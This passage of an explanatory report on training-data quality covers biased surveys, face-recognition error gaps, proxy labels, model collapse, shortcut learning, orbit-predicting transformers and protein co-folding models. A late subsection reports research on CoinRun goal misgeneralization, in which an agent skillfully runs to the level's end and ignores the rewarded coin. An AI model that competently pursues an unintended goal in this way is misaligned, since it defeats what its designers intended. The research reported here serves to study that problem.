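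This is evidence that the models handle the two kinds of row differently. It counts against the version of the lookup theory that requires the numbers to match, but it fits the looser version, because the models had seen many other slope calculations. The researchers examined only a small sample of the training data. They acknowledge that documents outside it could contain the answers and have more influence, though they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. The study doesn't cover harder reasoning or measure what share of a model's answers come from rules.

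### Problems without published answers

Another approach is to test models on problems whose answers could not have been in the training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, did this with 68 unsolved problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

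Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, from September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in additional attempts with larger budgets, and all attempts together cost over $220,000. According to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the problems had solutions by 29 October, counting solutions from anyone, with or without AI. Many came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The page also says that the training data of every model tested so far ended before the first of these solutions appeared.

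The successes show that a model can produce a correct proof that nobody had published, but not that it invented a new method. *FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI's paper on the benchmark, points out that a solution may recombine known techniques, which can be legitimate research, and that it is often hard to judge how much is new. Cunningham's theory allows for such recombination, so these proofs do not refute it.

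The failures are not strong evidence for the theory either. The problems are difficult as well as unfamiliar, since mathematicians had not solved them. Writing a proof in Lean can also be a large task in itself. For another Erdős problem, an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalize.

Tasks that are unfamiliar but easy for people are a better test of the prediction about rarity. The organisation ARC Prize designs such tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public, without special training, solved each task in the second version of its test, ARC-AGI-2. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in an unfamiliar interactive environment. The model has to act to find out how the environment works and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it.

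In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's unpublished environments. The software connecting the model to the environments let it carry forward notes of its choice. With different software that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests, Astra scored 99.9%. A low score can therefore reflect how much a model can remember during the test as well as how well it copes with new tasks.

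A model could not get these scores by looking up stored solutions to the hidden environments, unless some had leaked. It has to work out part of the answer from what it observes during the test. But even secret environments may resemble the training data. Developers can train models on many other games and puzzles, which may call for the same kinds of exploration, and the scores do not show how much a model relies on that training.

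## Biased data: why more of it does not help

Adding birthdays to a training dataset always has some value, because a model can learn each one. But a biased dataset can grow a thousandfold with almost no gain. A dataset is biased when its rows or labels differ systematically from those the model will encounter in use. Collecting more data in the same way reproduces the difference.

### Two parts of an error

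Suppose half of a city's residents support a new tram line, but supporters are slightly more willing to answer pollsters, so polls show 52% support on average. Each poll also has a random error that depends on who happens to answer. The typical random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, but the bias stays at two percentage points. The square of the typical total error is the sum of the squares of the bias and the typical random error.

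| Answers | Random part | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 2 points | 5.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 2 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 2 points | 2.0 points |

A model can pick up the same kind of error. Suppose half of the customers with a certain purchase history like a product, and satisfied customers write reviews twice as often as dissatisfied ones. Two thirds of their reviews are then positive. A model trained on these reviews will estimate that such a customer has about a 67% chance of being satisfied, and more reviews will only bring the estimate closer to 67%, rather than to the true 50%. Testing the model on reviews kept out of training doesn't reveal the problem, because those reviews overrepresent satisfied customers too. The Occam bound doesn't help either, since it covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the training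 examples.

This can happen only if the answer varies among people with the same input. When the input determines the output, as in addition, a lopsided choice of rows cannot make any label wrong, though it can still leave the model with too few rows of some kinds.

### What a biased dataset is worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, calculates how large a random sample would have to be to match a biased dataset. Let f be the fraction of the population in the dataset. Let ρ be the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the dataset and giving a certain answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the answers, then the dataset's average differs from the true average by

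error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

To derive this, we give each person a number R, which is 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else, and a number G for their answer. The dataset's average equals the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the true average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. By the definition of correlation, that covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing by f gives the formula. The formula is exact however the data were collected, as long as the recorded answers are true.

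A random sample of m people, from a much larger population, typically misses by σ/√m. Setting the two errors equal gives the effective sample size,

m ≈ (f/(1 − f)) / ρ².

Random sampling keeps ρ near 1/√N in a population of N people, which is about 0.00008 for the roughly 140 million voters in the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large survey of that election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 between responding to the survey and saying one would vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are only as accurate as answers from about 400 people drawn at random, a figure given by (0.01/0.99)/0.005². The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers is 0.06 percentage points, but the actual error would be about 2.5 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

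If voters split evenly and 1% of them answer, a correlation of 0.005 means that 0.95% of Trump's supporters answer, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. Supporters are then about 10% less likely to answer, even though the correlation sounds negligible. The next table keeps that relative gap and enlarges the dataset.

| Supporters who answer | Others who answer | Answers | ρ (without its sign) | Effective sample size |
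|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95% | 1.05% | 2.3 million | 0.005 | About 400 |
| 1.9% | 2.1% | 4.6 million | 0.007 | About 400 |
| 47.5% | 52.5% | 115 million | 0.05 | About 400 |

The extra 112.7 million answers do not help, because supporters make up 47.5% of the dataset in every line. More answers would help only if they came disproportionately from the people who had been missing, which must happen as the dataset approaches the whole population.

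Nobody can estimate ρ from the dataset alone, since the data include no one who failed to answer. Meng could calculate it because the election showed how people had really voted. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies his method to a poll for the 2024 election and still finds non-response bias, although the pollsters had matched their sample to the population.

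Meng's formula is about averages over a population, and he leaves predictions about individuals to later work. The formula still applies to a model that estimates the average label for a particular kind of input, as in the reviews example. The population is then everyone with that kind of input.

### A survey with 250,000 answers a week

Researchers can rarely check large surveys against an official count, but they could for COVID-19 vaccination. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) figures for the share of American adults who had received a first dose.

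| Survey | Answers | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10. Its error of about 17 points is what a random sample of nine people typically produces when opinion is evenly split. By Meng's formula, a correlation of about 0.01 between whether people respond and what they answer is enough to cause an error this large, because the survey's 250,000 respondents were only about 0.1% of American adults. The smallest survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the official count in 10 of 11 rounds, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph. The official count may also have been wrong, but a 10% error in it would account for fewer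 than 10 of the 17 points.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of three others that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the official figure too. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 survey estimates of vaccination in Germany with a benchmark and found errors from −10.7 to +17.8 percentage points, with a median absolute error of 9.8.

*Big data, big problems* (2021) defends the Facebook survey as a way to detect trends quickly and in small areas. For decisions about where to send resources, it puts the survey's effective sample size at thousands or tens of thousands of answers a week. Meng likewise holds that the quality of a dataset depends on its use. But Bradley and colleagues found that the survey also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. The rank correlation between its ranking of the states and the official one was only 0.31 in March, although it rose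 to 0.78 by May. The survey may therefore have been useful for some comparisons, but its size alone did not make them reliable.

### Groups with few examples

A training dataset can also contain too few examples of a group for the model to do well on that group. The best-known case is *Gender Shades*, an audit by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) of three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. They tested the programs on official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table shows the share of each group that the programs misclassified.

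| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone | Everyone, with IJB-A's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 5.1% |

The last column uses the same error rates but weights the groups as in IJB-A, a US government benchmark in which 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. With these weights, each program appears to make only a third to a half as many errors.

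The companies did not disclose their training data, so outsiders could not confirm that it contained too few darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs could explain the gap. The South African pictures were sharp and consistent and included people of both skin types. In those pictures, Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

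These programs are long out of date, but audits still find gaps. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated an algorithm that British police used to search a national database of photographs. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* gives its false match rates at a lower setting as 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. A press report in the AI Incident Database puts the rate at 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. In the same report, the Home Office says it has since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

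The difference in error rates between groups does not always run in the same direction. In March 2026, a Cambridge study of a different police system found that the system correctly identified Black participants significantly more often than others, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The National Physical Laboratory found a similar tendency among men, but it was not statistically significant. Testers therefore have to measure a system's error rates for each group and each kind of error rather than infer them from the usual pattern.

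More data with the same mix can help a small group. If the group makes up 5% of the rows, a dataset of 10,000 rows contains 500 examples of it, and a dataset of a million contains 50,000. This is inefficient, because every thousand additional examples from the group come with 19,000 from everyone else. Adding data this way also fails if the group's rows are unrepresentative of the group, or if there are none.

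### How an average hides a gap

Suppose 95% of test cases come from a large group and 5% from a small one, and a model has an error rate of 2% on the large group and 30% on the small one. Its overall error on the test is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. If the two groups turn out to be equally common in use, and the error rate on each stays the same, the overall error is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%.

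The average also affects which improvements look worthwhile. Lowering the large group's error from 2% to 1% reduces the average by 0.95 points, while lowering the small group's error from 30% to 12% reduces it by only 0.9 points, so a developer who looks only at the average would choose the first. Training also tends to favor the large group when a model can't fit both groups well, because it usually minimizes an average over the training rows.

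Programs that estimate people's ages from photographs provide a real example. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* compares programs that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested in 2026. When every age from zero to 90 counted equally, Regula-000 had an average error of 3.00 years and ROC-003 had 3.26. When every photograph counted equally, ROC-003 had the lower error, 2.32 years against Regula-000's 2.58. ROC-003 did worse on the oldest people, who appeared in far fewer photographs. A buyer would need to know the ages of its own customers to choose between the two programs.

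### Labels that measure something else

A dataset can include every group in the right proportion and still have wrong labels. If annotators mislabel one photograph in ten at random, the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of picture, and more examples make it easier to find. Systematic mistakes are worse because they form patterns, which the model learns along with the correct ones.

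Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found racial bias in a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The program predicted the cost of a patient's care, which the health systems treated as a measure of need. But less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to the paper's abstract.

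More data would not have solved this. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly still ranks the second patient as needing less help. It has correctly filled in the exhaustive table's column for cost, but the health system wanted the column for need. More records of the same kind improve only the predictions of cost.

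The remedy is to change the label. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that the researchers reduced the bias by 84% by no longer relying on cost alone. But other measures of need can be biased in the same way. A count of diagnoses, for example, misses illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor.

### Data written by earlier models

As people publish more text written by language models, later models will train on some of it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that training each generation of models on the output of the one before leads to what they call model collapse. The models first lose rare cases and later produce a narrow range of outputs that has little in common with the original data.

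Part of the effect comes from chance. Suppose an expression makes up one in 10,000 items of human text, and each generation of models learns perfectly from 10,000 items produced by the previous one. The probability that the expression is missing from the first set is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. A model trained on such a set would never produce the expression, so later generations could not recover it. The probability of losing it within five generations is about 73%. An expression that makes up a tenth of the text would not be at similar risk for a long time.

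Larger datasets reduce this part of the problem. With a million items per generation, the rare expression appears about 100 times in the first set and is very unlikely to be missing. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally conclude in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that forgetting is slow in simple distributions when each generation has many samples. For a bell curve repeatedly fitted to 1,000 samples from the previous curve, the typical variance halves only about every 700 generations.

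The way models produce text can add a bias that larger datasets do not remove. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that widely used methods for generating text favour the most probable continuations, so even a perfect model would produce too much common text. If people end a sentence with one word 60% of the time and with another 40% of the time, a program that always picks the likelier word never writes the second one, no matter how many sentences it produces.

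Shumailov and colleagues used one such method, beam search, in their main experiment. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The model then generated a continuation for every passage in the training set, the next generation trained on those continuations, and so on. When later models trained on none of the original text, performance declined over the generations. Later models produced more of the text that the first model rated as probable, but also some text that it would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was only minor.

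Much of the later debate is about whether new data replaces the old. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites proofs that the variance must collapse if every generation trains only on synthetic data. By contrast, *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which keeping the earlier real and synthetic data prevented complete collapse. The second case is closer to the internet, where old human text remains when models add to it.

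Even if a model avoids complete collapse, it may not preserve rare cases in their original proportion. It might write fluent English but produce far less of some unusual kind of text than people do. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* cites an argument that languages with little written text and marginalized communities could suffer earlier and more severely, because they are often among the rare cases.

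### Reweighting and targeted collection

If developers know that the mix of groups in the data is wrong, they can correct for it by weighting the rows. Each row's weight is its group's share in use divided by that group's share in the data. Suppose 95% of a dataset's rows come from one group and 5% from another, and the two groups are equally common in use. The weights are 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53 for rows from the first group and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for rows from the second.

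Weighting corrects the mix but makes the result depend heavily on the 500 rows from the small group. The usual measure of the resulting loss of precision divides the number of rows by the average squared weight, which is about 5.3 here, so the 10,000 rows are worth about 1,900. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that this measure does not account for selection bias that remains after weighting, whereas Meng's does.

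To choose the weights, developers need to know which group each row belongs to and how common each group is in use. They also have to assume that, within each group, the people in the data resemble those who are missing. This assumption failed in the Household Pulse survey. The Census Bureau weighted it by age, sex, race, education and state, and the weighted sample matched the population on education. The weights reduced 75,000 answers to the equivalent of about 16,000 by the usual measure, yet the survey still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political views or living in a rural area could account for some of the error. The Bureau did not weight for either, and US census agencies are not allowed to ask about political preference.

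Weighting answers to match the official vaccination rate, as another survey began to do in June 2021, removes the error completely but requires already knowing that rate. The weighting may improve answers to related questions, such as why people refused the vaccine, if the same people were missing for the same reasons.

Weights can also have less effect on a large neural network than on a survey average. They set how much each error counts in training, but a network that fits every training row has little need to accept a larger error on one row to reduce the error on another.

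Targeted collection means looking for the missing rows instead of giving more weight to the existing ones. Ipsos, which ran the smallest of the three vaccination surveys, recruits people by post and gives tablets and internet access to those without internet at home. These people made up only 1% of one round (21 respondents), but leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a point, which increased the error. When Bradley and colleagues weighted that round by age and gender alone, as the Facebook survey essentially did, its estimate was still only 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. Most of Ipsos's advantage therefore came from how it recruited people.

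Developers can target data collection only at groups they know are missing and can reach. They also need a measurement that works for those groups, since collecting more cost records from patients who cannot see a doctor would not show how ill those patients are.

Neither method can recover rows that are missing from the data entirely. If a group makes up 5% of the cases in use and none of the dataset, the formula for its weight divides by zero, and there is no row to apply the weight to. If an expression has vanished from the output of a series of models, reweighting that output can't bring it back, and developers have to return to human text that contains it. Targeted collection can fill the gap with new data, but only after someone notices that the rows are missing. Until then, the model answers those cases with a rule it learned from other rows. That rule may also be correct for the missing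 group, but nothing in the dataset can confirm that.

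## Narrow data: when several rules fit the same examples

A dataset is narrow if it leaves out the variation that would separate the right rule from other rules that fit the same examples. This can happen even when the labels are correct and the mix of groups is right. In the eight-row example, a learner might see only the four rows whose first two bits are equal. If it picks the wrong one of those bits as its rule, it gets those four rows right and the other four wrong. Unlike biased data, which pushes a model towards a wrong answer, narrow data only fails to rule one out, so the outcome depends on which of the fitting rules the learner picks.

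### Shortcuts and underspecification

Suppose every photograph of a cow in a dataset shows grass, and no other photograph does. A model can then recognise cows by their shape or by the grass, and both rules fit every example. The grass rule is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that shortcuts do well on standard tests and fail only under more demanding conditions, such as when the cow is on a beach.

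D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. The training runs may differ only in their random starting values. D'Amour and colleagues found that such models behaved differently in stress tests, which deliberately use conditions that the training data lacks.

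Shortcuts and underspecification often occur together, but either can occur alone. If a network always picks up colour more easily than shape, every training run will produce a model that relies on grass, and these models will all make the same mistakes.

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so it has the same gaps. Suppose two rules for a yes-or-no question disagree on one in 10,000 inputs from that source, and one of the rules is always right. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no input on which they disagree. If it does contain one, the wrong rule still scores 99.9%. In use, the rules might disagree on 30% of inputs, and the wrong rule would get all of those wrong. If the rules never disagree on inputs from the original source, no test from that source can distinguish them, whatever its size.

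### A model that predicts orbits

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. For a single planet and its sun, both accounts give the same positions, but only Newton's gives the strength of the force, or the path of a planet when a third body pulls on it.

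Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. They left out the planets' pull on each other, which is tiny compared with the sun's, so every planet moved in an ellipse. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the planets' next positions.

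The model predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values (R² > 0.9999). A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the planet's last known position.

The researchers then trained the model a little further to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, scaled so that each planet's largest force was 1. This scaling removes the masses from the problem, so the model only had to learn that the force points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. Even so, it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

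A larger experiment used the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, without the scaling. The researchers applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that matches a set of numbers, to the model's predictions. Five random samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(e^(m₂))), and three of the five did not contain the distance. For comparison, the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times.

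This comparison favours the simple method, which received the planet's mass directly. The transformer could not infer that mass from the positions, because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on it. The transformer also failed the scaled test, which avoids this problem. It failed again when trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal much more about both masses. The formula in that case was F ∝ m₁/e^r.

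If the model's predictions follow no simple formula, a search will return a different formula for each sample, so the five formulas do not show that the model contains five laws. The experiment shows that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but not what the model was doing instead.

Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and the networks' top-ranked next move was legal more than 99% of the time. When the researchers further trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong. But the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one, so a network can predict legal moves without telling such boards apart.

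These networks had still learned a good deal about the board. A transformer trained from scratch to identify which player had more pieces was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 95.6% for one that had first been trained on lists of moves. A model can therefore learn more than its training task requires without learning the complete rule.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. However, the instructions did not identify the numbers as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems. The test is therefore weak evidence about these models and gives little information about newer ones.

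### Two rules from the same orbits

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the form of the inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. The model had to learn from the data which symbols stood for neighbouring positions, much as the networks trained on remainder arithmetic had to learn what their symbols meant. It learned this only roughly. A linear formula for reading the coordinates from the model's representation of the symbols had an R² of 0.86. A model that represents positions this imprecisely cannot calculate distances accurately, and the force depends on distance.

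Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the plain coordinates of a single planet. During training, they added a little noise to the earlier positions so that the models would learn to correct small errors instead of letting them build up. They varied how many past positions a model could use, and searched its internal activity for the force and for the numbers that describe the orbit's ellipse, such as its length and width.

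| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |

Two positions give the planet's place and approximate velocity, which is enough to predict its next position using Newton's laws. With a hundred positions, a model can instead fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve. Training on the same orbits therefore led to either rule, depending on how many past positions the network was designed to use.

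The model with 100 positions also predicted future positions more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A developer who compared the two models on ordinary test data would have kept that one, even though it represented the force less accurately.

These experiments were simpler than the original ones, with one planet at a time and a sun of constant mass. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based model to do better in unfamiliar situations, but did not test this. They also chose the limit of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law. Someone looking for an unknown law would have to guess the limit.

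### Why so few protein structures were enough

Protein structure prediction is one of the clearest successes of learning from a small part of a huge table. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. There are 20 common amino acids, so a chain of 100 has 20^100, or about 10^130, possible sequences. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* reports almost 220 million known sequences, but just over 180,000 measured structures, which cover about 55,000 distinct proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which learned from such structures and reached nearly the accuracy of laboratory measurements for a large share of proteins.

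One reason is that natural proteins reuse a limited set of shapes. *Piecing Together the History of Protein Folds From a Fragmented Evolutionary Record* reports that classification systems recognise up to about 7,000 folds, or basic arrangements, in measured structures. A survey of predicted structures added another 7,000. *Tracing Evolution Through Protein Structures* reports that, in many well-studied organisms, researchers can match nearly 80% of proteins to families with known structures.

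Another pattern is that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over millions of years of evolution, because a change in one often makes a matching change in the other advantageous. A model can find such pairs by comparing related sequences from many species, then infer which parts of the chain lie close together, even if nobody has measured the structure of any of those proteins.

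AlphaFold 2 searches for related sequences in two databases of 2.4 billion and 1.2 billion entries, according to *Clustering the protein universe of life using DIAMOND DeepClust*. Its measured structures are therefore only a small part of the data it uses. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, credit the evolutionary signal in related sequences for AlphaFold 2's success on difficult proteins that resemble none of the measured ones. The model does worse on proteins with no known relatives.

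### Molecules in altered pockets

Newer programs, called co-folding models, predict a protein's shape together with the position of a ligand, a small molecule that binds to it. Many drugs are ligands. In one standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within two ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position in about 81% of cases, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

A model could correctly predict where a ligand binds to a protein using either of two rules. It could work out which positions are physically favourable, given the shapes and electric charges involved. Or it could recognise the protein's family and place the ligand where ligands usually bind in that family. Related natural proteins often have similar binding pockets, so the two rules mostly agree on known structures.

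Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, made inputs for which the two rules give different answers. They started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They made three altered versions of its sequence, each with different replacements for the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP, and gave them to four models. They also simulated the physics to estimate how much of the time ATP would stay bound.

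| Replacement | Effect on the pocket | Time bound in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 61% |
| All glycine | Loses the side chains that hold ATP | 42% |
| All phenylalanine | Fills with bulky groups | 0% |
| Each by a dissimilar amino acid | Changes its shape and chemistry | 0% |

With glycine, all four models left ATP roughly where it had been. This is weak evidence against them, because ATP stayed in the pocket 42% of the time in the simulation. The results for the other two replacements are stronger evidence. When phenylalanine filled the pocket, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still placed ATP entirely inside it, and AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it only partly. With dissimilar amino acids, all four models kept ATP in the original site. Several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

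CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorized the structure. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the protein MEK1 and a drug-like molecule, a complex that was in none of the training sets. Three models again hardly moved the ligand. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, had not placed it correctly even in the unaltered protein.

AlphaFold 3 was also tested with the same three replacements on 285 other complexes. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed in the same position after each replacement. Among its most confident predictions, the share with the ligand in its original position fell from 78% to between 42% and 52%. The model therefore responded to the changes, but far less often than it should have.

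Masters and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models' input includes related sequences and structures found by searching databases. Changing 11 amino acids in a chain of nearly 300 hardly affects which ones the search finds, so most of the input stays the same.

AlphaFold 3's predictions for whole proteins are similarly stable. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced up to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins with ones chosen to be as disruptive as possible. With 40% replaced, the model still predicted the same overall shape for single-chain proteins on average. The researchers compared each prediction only with the model's prediction for the original protein, and no experiment shows how the altered proteins would really fold. They also tested 15 proteins that laboratory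 experiments have shown to switch shape after certain changes, and AlphaFold 3 mostly still predicted the original shape.

### A test that looks strict

Developers usually test co-folding models on structures published after the training cutoff. Škrinjar and colleagues assembled 2,600 such complexes and scored each from 0 to 100 on how closely its pocket and the ligand's position in it matched the nearest training example. All four models they tested did much better on complexes similar to the training data than on dissimilar ones.

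About 75% of the ligands in these newer complexes scored above 50, as did 87% of those in PoseBusters, a popular test set. A good average on such a test therefore mostly reflects performance on familiar cases.

Škrinjar and colleagues also ran two comparisons. In the first, they gave a conventional physics-based program the protein's true shape and had it place the ligand. It did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the unfamiliar ones are not harder in themselves. In the second, they copied the ligand's position from the most similar training complex, with a few small adjustments. On familiar complexes, this did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 when they judged only the ligand's position. Both comparisons used information that a real user would lack, such as which complex is best to copy, but the second still shows that a model could get much of its score without the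 physical rule.

### The coin at the end of the level

Narrow training can also leave open what a program should aim for. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and learns from rewards instead of correct outputs. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the agent starts at the left of each level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin.

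*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned exactly the same rewards. When the coin was moved to random places, the agent often missed it and ran to the end anyway. It had learned to get past the obstacles but not what the reward was for. An agent like this can be more troublesome than one that breaks down in a new situation, because it competently pursues the wrong aim.

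The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. The agents ignored the coin less often as the share of such levels grew. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within only the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to collect it wherever it was.

More than one rule still fit that training data. "Run to the last fifth, then look for the coin" would have earned the same rewards as "get the coin", so the agent's inductive bias must have excluded the first rule. The new positions had ruled out the one rival rule that the agent would otherwise have learned.

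*CoinRun* (2023) presents a method, ACE, for correcting the agent without new rewards. ACE continued training on unrewarded levels with the coin in other places, and the paper reports that the resulting agent pursued the coin. Such levels can show an agent that the coin and the wall are separate, but not which one the designers intended as the goal, so ACE must rely on some further assumption to choose between them.

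### Does more data remove shortcuts?

A large and varied dataset is more likely to contain cases in which one feature appears without another that usually accompanies it, such as a cow on a beach. The coin experiments are consistent with this, as are the experiments on task diversity described earlier. The protein studies also offer some support. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the models did better on unfamiliar complexes when the ligand had close relatives in more than 100 training complexes. Such ligands appear in many different proteins, so a model cannot learn to associate them with a single pocket.

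*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites a favourable result for AlphaFold 2, which draws on very broad evolutionary data. Researchers searched for new ligands using either its predicted protein shapes or structures measured after its training data ended, and found similar numbers of ligands, of similar quality, with each. AlphaFold 2 did not place the ligands itself, so this is evidence only about protein shapes. Co-folding models must also predict how ligands bind. In tests by Škrinjar and colleagues, these models usually found the correct pocket, and most of their mistakes were in how the ligand sat inside it.

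Other results show that a larger dataset can leave a shortcut in place. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, was trained on over 25,000 more database entries. More of the test complexes therefore resembled its training data, but it did no better than Boltz-1 on complexes with the same degree of similarity to the training data. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* found the same for ligands that are short chains of amino acids. Boltz-2 was the most accurate model on complexes that overlapped with its training data, but slightly less accurate than two models with smaller training sets on complexes that did not.

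The orbit model is another example, since it did not learn an accurate map of space from 20 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues studied a simpler task with one coordinate and found that, beyond a certain point, more data improved the map only slowly. Reducing the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 improved it greatly.

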